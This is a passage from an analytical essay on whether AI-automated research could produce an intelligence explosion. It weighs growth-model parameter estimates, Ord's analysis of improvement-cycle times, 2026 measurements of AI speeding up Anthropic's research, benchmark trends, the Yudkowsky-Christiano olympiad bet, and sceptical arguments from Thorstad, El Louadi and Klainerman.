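They then replaced raw computing power with the number of experiments a company could run at nearly the size of its best model. A company whose computing power grows tenfold can run no more of these experiments if its best model also takes ten times as much computing power to train. With this measure, they estimated σ at −0.10, which is impossible in theory but statistically indistinguishable from zero. The data from the same companies therefore support an explosion if research depends on raw computing power,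 but count against one if it depends on the number of near-full-size experiments.

Neither estimate is reliable. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research computing, so they assumed, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024, that every company always used a third as much computing for research as for training. This assumption holds the number of large experiments constant, and they concede that it could make their second estimate badly wrong. The first estimate fell from 2.58 to 0.89, below the critical value of 1, when they calculated computing prices differently.

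The dispute depends on whether small experiments can show what will work in large models. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, argue that better algorithms have made training runs and experiments more efficient, so researchers could keep speeding them up on the same chips. Whitfill and Wu's second model rules this out, because the same algorithms also make the best model more powerful, and the experiments have to grow with it. Eth and Davidson's reply works if a company can learn what it needs from experiments of a fixed size and use the compute saved to run more of them.

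The models' treatment of crowding is another weak point. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* criticises the standard assumption that every doubling of researchers speeds up progress by the same proportion, however many there already are. A value of λ estimated from a field with thousands of researchers may not hold for one with 100 million. The article still concludes that automated research will produce a technological explosion, though probably later than the standard models predict.

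Jones (2025), an economist at Northwestern University, identifies three things that determine how much AI can speed up any field: the share of research tasks it performs, how productive it is at them, and how severe the bottlenecks are. When every task has to be completed in turn, research goes ten times as fast if AI does 90 per cent of the work instantly and people do the rest at their usual speed. At 99 per cent, it goes a hundred times as fast. Automating the last few tasks can therefore speed up research more than automating all the earlier ones, so a steady rise in automation can produce a sharp rise in speed near the end.

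### Thorstad's case against the growth assumptions

The philosopher David Thorstad doubts that any such acceleration would last long. In a 2024 paper, *Against the Singularity Hypothesis*, he argued that an extraordinary claim about growth needs correspondingly strong evidence, and that philosophers such as Bostrom had not supplied it. He expected growth to slow because good ideas become harder to find, one slow part of the process tends to hold back the rest, and computers run into physical limits. Intelligence also seems to grow much more slowly than the resources put into it.

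The models already include the first two reasons as β and σ, so these reasons are arguments about the sizes of those parameters. For example, doubling the density of computer chips now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s, which is a large fall in productivity. But chip density has doubled about 21 times since then, while the number of researchers has doubled only about four times. The ratio λ/β is therefore about 5, well above 1. If more advanced chips had supplied the additional researchers, progress would have accelerated despite the falling productivity. The calculation leaves out the cost of factories, which has risen enormously, and Thorstad's point about bottlenecks applies to them.

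His burden-of-proof argument is stronger. The models extrapolate over many orders of magnitude from data that cover only a few, and the ratio for software could be above or below 1. But an abrupt takeoff doesn't require indefinite growth. If the limit is high, a few years of acceleration before reaching it would take AI far beyond human ability.

Thorstad's comparison of intelligence with resources depends on how one measures intelligence. In chess, computing power has grown exponentially while ratings have risen roughly linearly. Ord points out that the Elo scale is logarithmic. A gain of 400 points multiplies a player's odds of winning by ten, so linear growth in Elo is exponential growth in the odds. People can describe the same record as linear or exponential, and the chess data don't determine which description they should use.

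### When the choice of scale matters

Whether AI ability grows faster than exponentially depends on the scale used to measure it, but Ord shows that whether it reaches infinity in finite time depends less on that choice. If a quantity rises without limit by a certain date, so does its logarithm, so switching between the two scales doesn't change whether there is an infinity or when it comes.

Two measures of the same AI progress can show different trends if one has a maximum and the other doesn't. Suppose an AI makes one mistake in every 100 tasks, then one in 1,000, then none. The average number of tasks between mistakes goes from 100 to 1,000 to infinity, while the success rate goes from 99 per cent to 99.9 and then to 100. The infinite value means only that the AI has become perfectly reliable at one kind of task.

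Ord sees this problem in "time horizon", a popular measure from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. Time horizon is the length of the tasks, in human working time, that an AI can complete with a given reliability. An AI's time horizon could rise to infinity even if the AI still lacked creativity or couldn't learn from experience.

Ord also notes that the A in the research equation stands for efficiency. The equation describes a growing number of researchers whose ability stays the same, so it resembles human population growth more than the evolution of a better brain. Since a company could also use its research to make AI more intelligent, Ord suggests treating the model as something of a lower bound. No model that fits data yet answers Good and Yudkowsky's question of how quickly a mind can improve itself.

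### The time it takes to complete a cycle

AI improves in steps. A company designs, trains and tests a model before using it to help design the next. Ord calls the length of this cycle the generation time. If each cycle brings a 10 per cent gain, ability doubles in about 7.3 cycles. That takes 182 years if a cycle lasts 25 years, roughly a chimpanzee generation, and 3.6 years if it lasts six months.

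This is the sound part of the argument that faster cycles mean faster growth. But the calculation assumes a constant gain per cycle, which evolutionary history gives us no reason to expect.

The equations of Kremer, Solomonoff and Davidson treat improvement as continuous, which obscures the importance of the improvement cycle. If each cycle takes a fixed time, ability can't reach infinity by any date, because only a finite number of cycles fit in before then and each adds a finite amount. For example, ability A reaches infinity in finite time under the equation dA/dt = A², but if A² is added to A once a year, A grows very fast and stays finite.

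Ord proves that progress becomes infinite in finite time if and only if the lengths of all the cycles add up to a finite total and the gains add up to an infinite one. If cycle lengths shrink as 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, their total is infinite, so no gain per cycle is large enough. If they shrink very slightly faster, their total is finite, and even gains that shrink as 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on are enough.

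In practice, cycles can't keep getting shorter. Suppose the first cycle takes 12 months, each later cycle is a fifth shorter than the last, and every cycle brings a 10 per cent gain. With no minimum length, infinitely many cycles would fit into 60 months, so the next table sets a minimum of one month per cycle.

| Cycles completed | Length of latest cycle (months) | Months elapsed | Ability |
|---|---|---|---|
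| 1 | 12 | 12 | 1.1 |
| 4 | 6.1 | 35 | 1.5 |
| 8 | 2.5 | 50 | 2.1 |
| 12 | 1.03 | 56 | 3.1 |
| 16 | 1 | 60 | 4.6 |
| 24 | 1 | 68 | 9.8 |

The cycle reaches its minimum after about 56 months, and ability then grows by 10 per cent a month. At 60 months, when ability becomes infinite in the version without a minimum, it is 4.6 times its starting level in this one. But growth has risen from 10 per cent a year to more than 200 per cent a year, so takeoff can still be fast even though the minimum cycle time keeps ability finite.

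Ord thinks a real intelligence explosion could start with a period of acceleration as machines replace people, then become a much faster exponential, then level off as ability approaches some limit. The steps that matter most might each take far more than a month, even at their fastest. A new way of making chips can take decades, and a better training method takes months. AI can revise its tools and instructions in seconds, but these are only a small part of what makes it capable.

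Ord also concludes from these results that, without strong assumptions about the rest of the curve, no measurement over a limited period can confirm or rule out that ability will become infinite in a finite time. For example, if ability grew by 10 per cent one month, 20 the next and 30 the next, and the pattern continued, it would follow roughly e^(0.05t²), with t in months. This is faster than exponential but never becomes infinite, though many people would take the early data for hyperbolic growth. Ord suggests requiring companies to report their cycle times, since a cycle that has stopped shortening would be a useful warning that acceleration is about to end.

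### How much AI speeds up AI research

Companies have begun to measure the start of the self-improvement loop, so forecasters no longer have to guess about it. Anthropic estimated that its model Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1 per cent in February (Campbell 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, and people still supervised the work.

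If Claude did 26 per cent of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, research would go 1.35 times as fast. The real gain could be smaller, because people have to check the results, or larger, because AI also helps with work that it doesn't lead, so the share of work alone doesn't determine the gain in speed.

According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), Anthropic said in its August 2026 risk report that AI had made its research significantly faster, but that the company didn't yet believe the pace had doubled. SiliconANGLE adds that the company was less confident of this than before. From August to October, METR examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed staff. According to Globaia's summary, METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March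 2024 to October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised METR. METR attributed about 80 per cent of the speed-up to AI, with substantial uncertainty.

METR's estimate is better evidence than the staff surveys Anthropic used earlier. In a review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) warned that the survey questions are hard to answer accurately and asked for a larger sample. It also found that Anthropic had counted one missing response as a negative answer.

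Even a correct productivity figure would not show how fast AI is improving, because that also depends on computing power. Anthropic had estimated that doubling overall progress would require roughly a 40-fold productivity gain, about ten times what it observed. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* disputes this and guesses that researchers working five times as fast would be enough. It interprets the AI Futures Project's model as implying that they would need to work about eight times as fast. If progress rises as a fixed power of researchers' speed, a fourfold gain in speed would have very different effects under the three estimates.

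| Estimate | Speed-up of researchers that doubles progress | Progress if researchers work 4 times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 40 times | 1.3 times as fast |
| AI Futures Project | 8 times | 1.6 times as fast |
| Redwood Research | 5 times | 1.8 times as fast |

The dispute over bottlenecks thus already affects how people interpret present data. All three figures are compatible with METR's range of 1.3 to 3.

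Software is also only one source of progress. Genewein and colleagues estimate that each year better hardware multiplies effective compute by 1.5, greater spending by 2.5 and better algorithms by 3, for a combined factor of about 11. If AI doubled the pace of algorithmic progress, the factor for algorithms would rise from 3 to 9 and the combined factor to about 34. On a logarithmic scale, overall progress would be only 45 per cent faster.

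A doubled pace favours the view that AI would become useful in research before it could run the research alone. Christiano predicted that mediocre self-improvers would come before great ones, and METR found that the speed-up came mainly from AI helping human researchers. But the figures don't show that the exponent is above 1, because progress speeds up whenever machines take over work from people, even if the loop would slow down once they had taken over all of it.

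Lermen (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, predicts a fully automated research system by 2028. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gives a 60 per cent chance that AI research will need no human involvement by the end of 2028.

### Rising scores on tests

Tests of AI ability also show faster progress. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* combines many tests into one index and finds that the best score began rising about 90 per cent faster in April 2024. METR's time horizon had been doubling every seven months and now doubles about every four, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. This raises its yearly growth from a little over threefold to about eightfold.

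The acceleration in 2024 coincided with the arrival of reasoning models and greater use of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. Because people developed those methods, the acceleration is better evidence that a new technique can raise the growth rate, as Hanson's growth modes did on a much larger scale, than that AI had begun to speed up its own development.

Some of the abilities needed for research are also improving. The Next Web describes an Anthropic experiment that took difficult points in real projects and compared Claude's choice of the next step with a human researcher's. Claude matched the human's judgement 51 per cent of the time in November 2025 and 64 per cent in April 2026. The result is relevant to Byrnes's argument that open-ended progress requires choosing good ideas as well as producing them.

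The most dramatic scores come from mathematics. When Epoch AI introduced Tier 4 of FrontierMath, a set of research-level problems, in July 2025, the best model solved about 5 per cent. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent on a revised version, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated. This is strong evidence against predictions of slow progress in calendar time, but little evidence about whether progress was steady or sudden. The score rose by 93 percentage points, the failure rate fell 40-fold, and the odds of solving a problem rose nearly 800-fold. A steady improvement in the odds would look like a sudden jump in the score.

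### The olympiad bet

Yudkowsky and Christiano bet on whether an AI could win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, by 2025. In late 2021 Yudkowsky put the probability at 16 per cent or more, and Christiano put it at 8 per cent. Christiano also gave a 4 per cent chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem in any of the contests. They counted the sixth problem as the hardest, with a rule for using the third instead in some years. Christiano published the terms in February 2022.

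In July 2025 experimental systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved the first five of the six problems, scoring 35 out of 42 points, exactly enough for gold. A Google DeepMind system had solved the sixth problem in 2024, but that year's hardest problem under the rule was the third, which it didn't solve. Yudkowsky therefore won on the gold medal, but the event to which Christiano had given a 4 per cent probability did not occur.

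Yudkowsky had thought an AI gold medal twice as probable as Christiano had, so the result should double the odds of his view relative to Christiano's. Someone who had considered the two views equally likely would now give Yudkowsky's a probability of 67 per cent. If no AI had won gold, the odds of Christiano's view would have risen by only about 10 per cent, because both men had thought that outcome likely.

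The bet tested how fast AI would improve at mathematics, which is only indirectly related to takeoff. In 2024 Google DeepMind's systems had scored 28 points, one short of gold. Someone who expects smooth progress would predict a near miss followed by a success a year later, even though the success came sooner than Christiano thought likely.

### An economy that has hardly changed

The economic figures show much slower change than the test scores. According to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, output per hour in American businesses outside farming was 2.1 per cent higher in the third quarter of 2026 than a year before. At that rate, output per hour would take 33 years to double. This gives no sign that the four-year doubling of output that Christiano's slow takeoff requires is about to begin.

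Yudkowsky had suggested that output might grow normally until a dangerous AI appeared. This fits well with a year in which AI saturated a research-level mathematics test while productivity rose by 2.1 per cent. Such a year also fits Christiano's view if AI is still some way from replacing most workers or if firms need time to reorganise around it. The productivity figure would be strong evidence against his view only if AI became able to transform the economy within a year while growth remained ordinary.

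Fast progress inside AI companies can leave national statistics almost unchanged while the sector is small, as in Hanson's account of how a growth mode begins. National productivity is therefore a late indicator of takeoff, even if takeoff is gradual.

### Doubts about self-sustaining acceleration

Some critics see no evidence of an intelligence explosion. In *Humanity in the Age of AI* (November 2025), El Louadi argued that every test of self-improvement had produced modest gains for a cycle or two and then levelled off, and that people had devised every major advance in AI design. He reasoned that if AI were automating its own development, each improvement should be getting cheaper. But he estimated that yearly spending on AI research had risen from $52 billion to $250 billion, while the yearly gain on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, had fallen from 16.1 points to 3.6.

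MMLU is a poor choice for that comparison because the best models already score around 90 per cent and could no longer gain 16 points in a year, however much they improved. El Louadi's description of the experiments was largely right, but he wrote before the 2026 measurements, which showed AI contributing to most of a roughly twofold speed-up.

The mathematician Klainerman wrote *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) after AI had solved several famous problems in his field. He accepts that systems such as the Darwin Gödel Machine can improve some of the machinery they learn with, but still denies that this comes close to a self-sustaining acceleration of general intelligence. He expects people to go on supplying the new ideas that major improvements in AI require. He argues that an optimisation process needs a goal, and that nobody could have written down the goal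 whose pursuit would lead to calculus or quantum mechanics.

Klainerman supports this with a biological analogy. Chemists have made many of the components of living cells, but after seventy years they still can't assemble these into a self-sustaining cell. Components that work separately may interfere with one another. Likewise, he thinks, a company could automate many parts of AI research without getting a system that keeps improving unaided.

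The analogy has a weakness that matters for takeoff speed, because a cell dies without an essential part but an AI company can give the missing part's job to a person. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, but that it was speeding up progress anyway. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* similarly describes full recursive self-improvement as neither achieved nor inevitable. If Klainerman is right, the pace of progress will depend on how fast people can supply the missing ideas, and it could still accelerate greatly.
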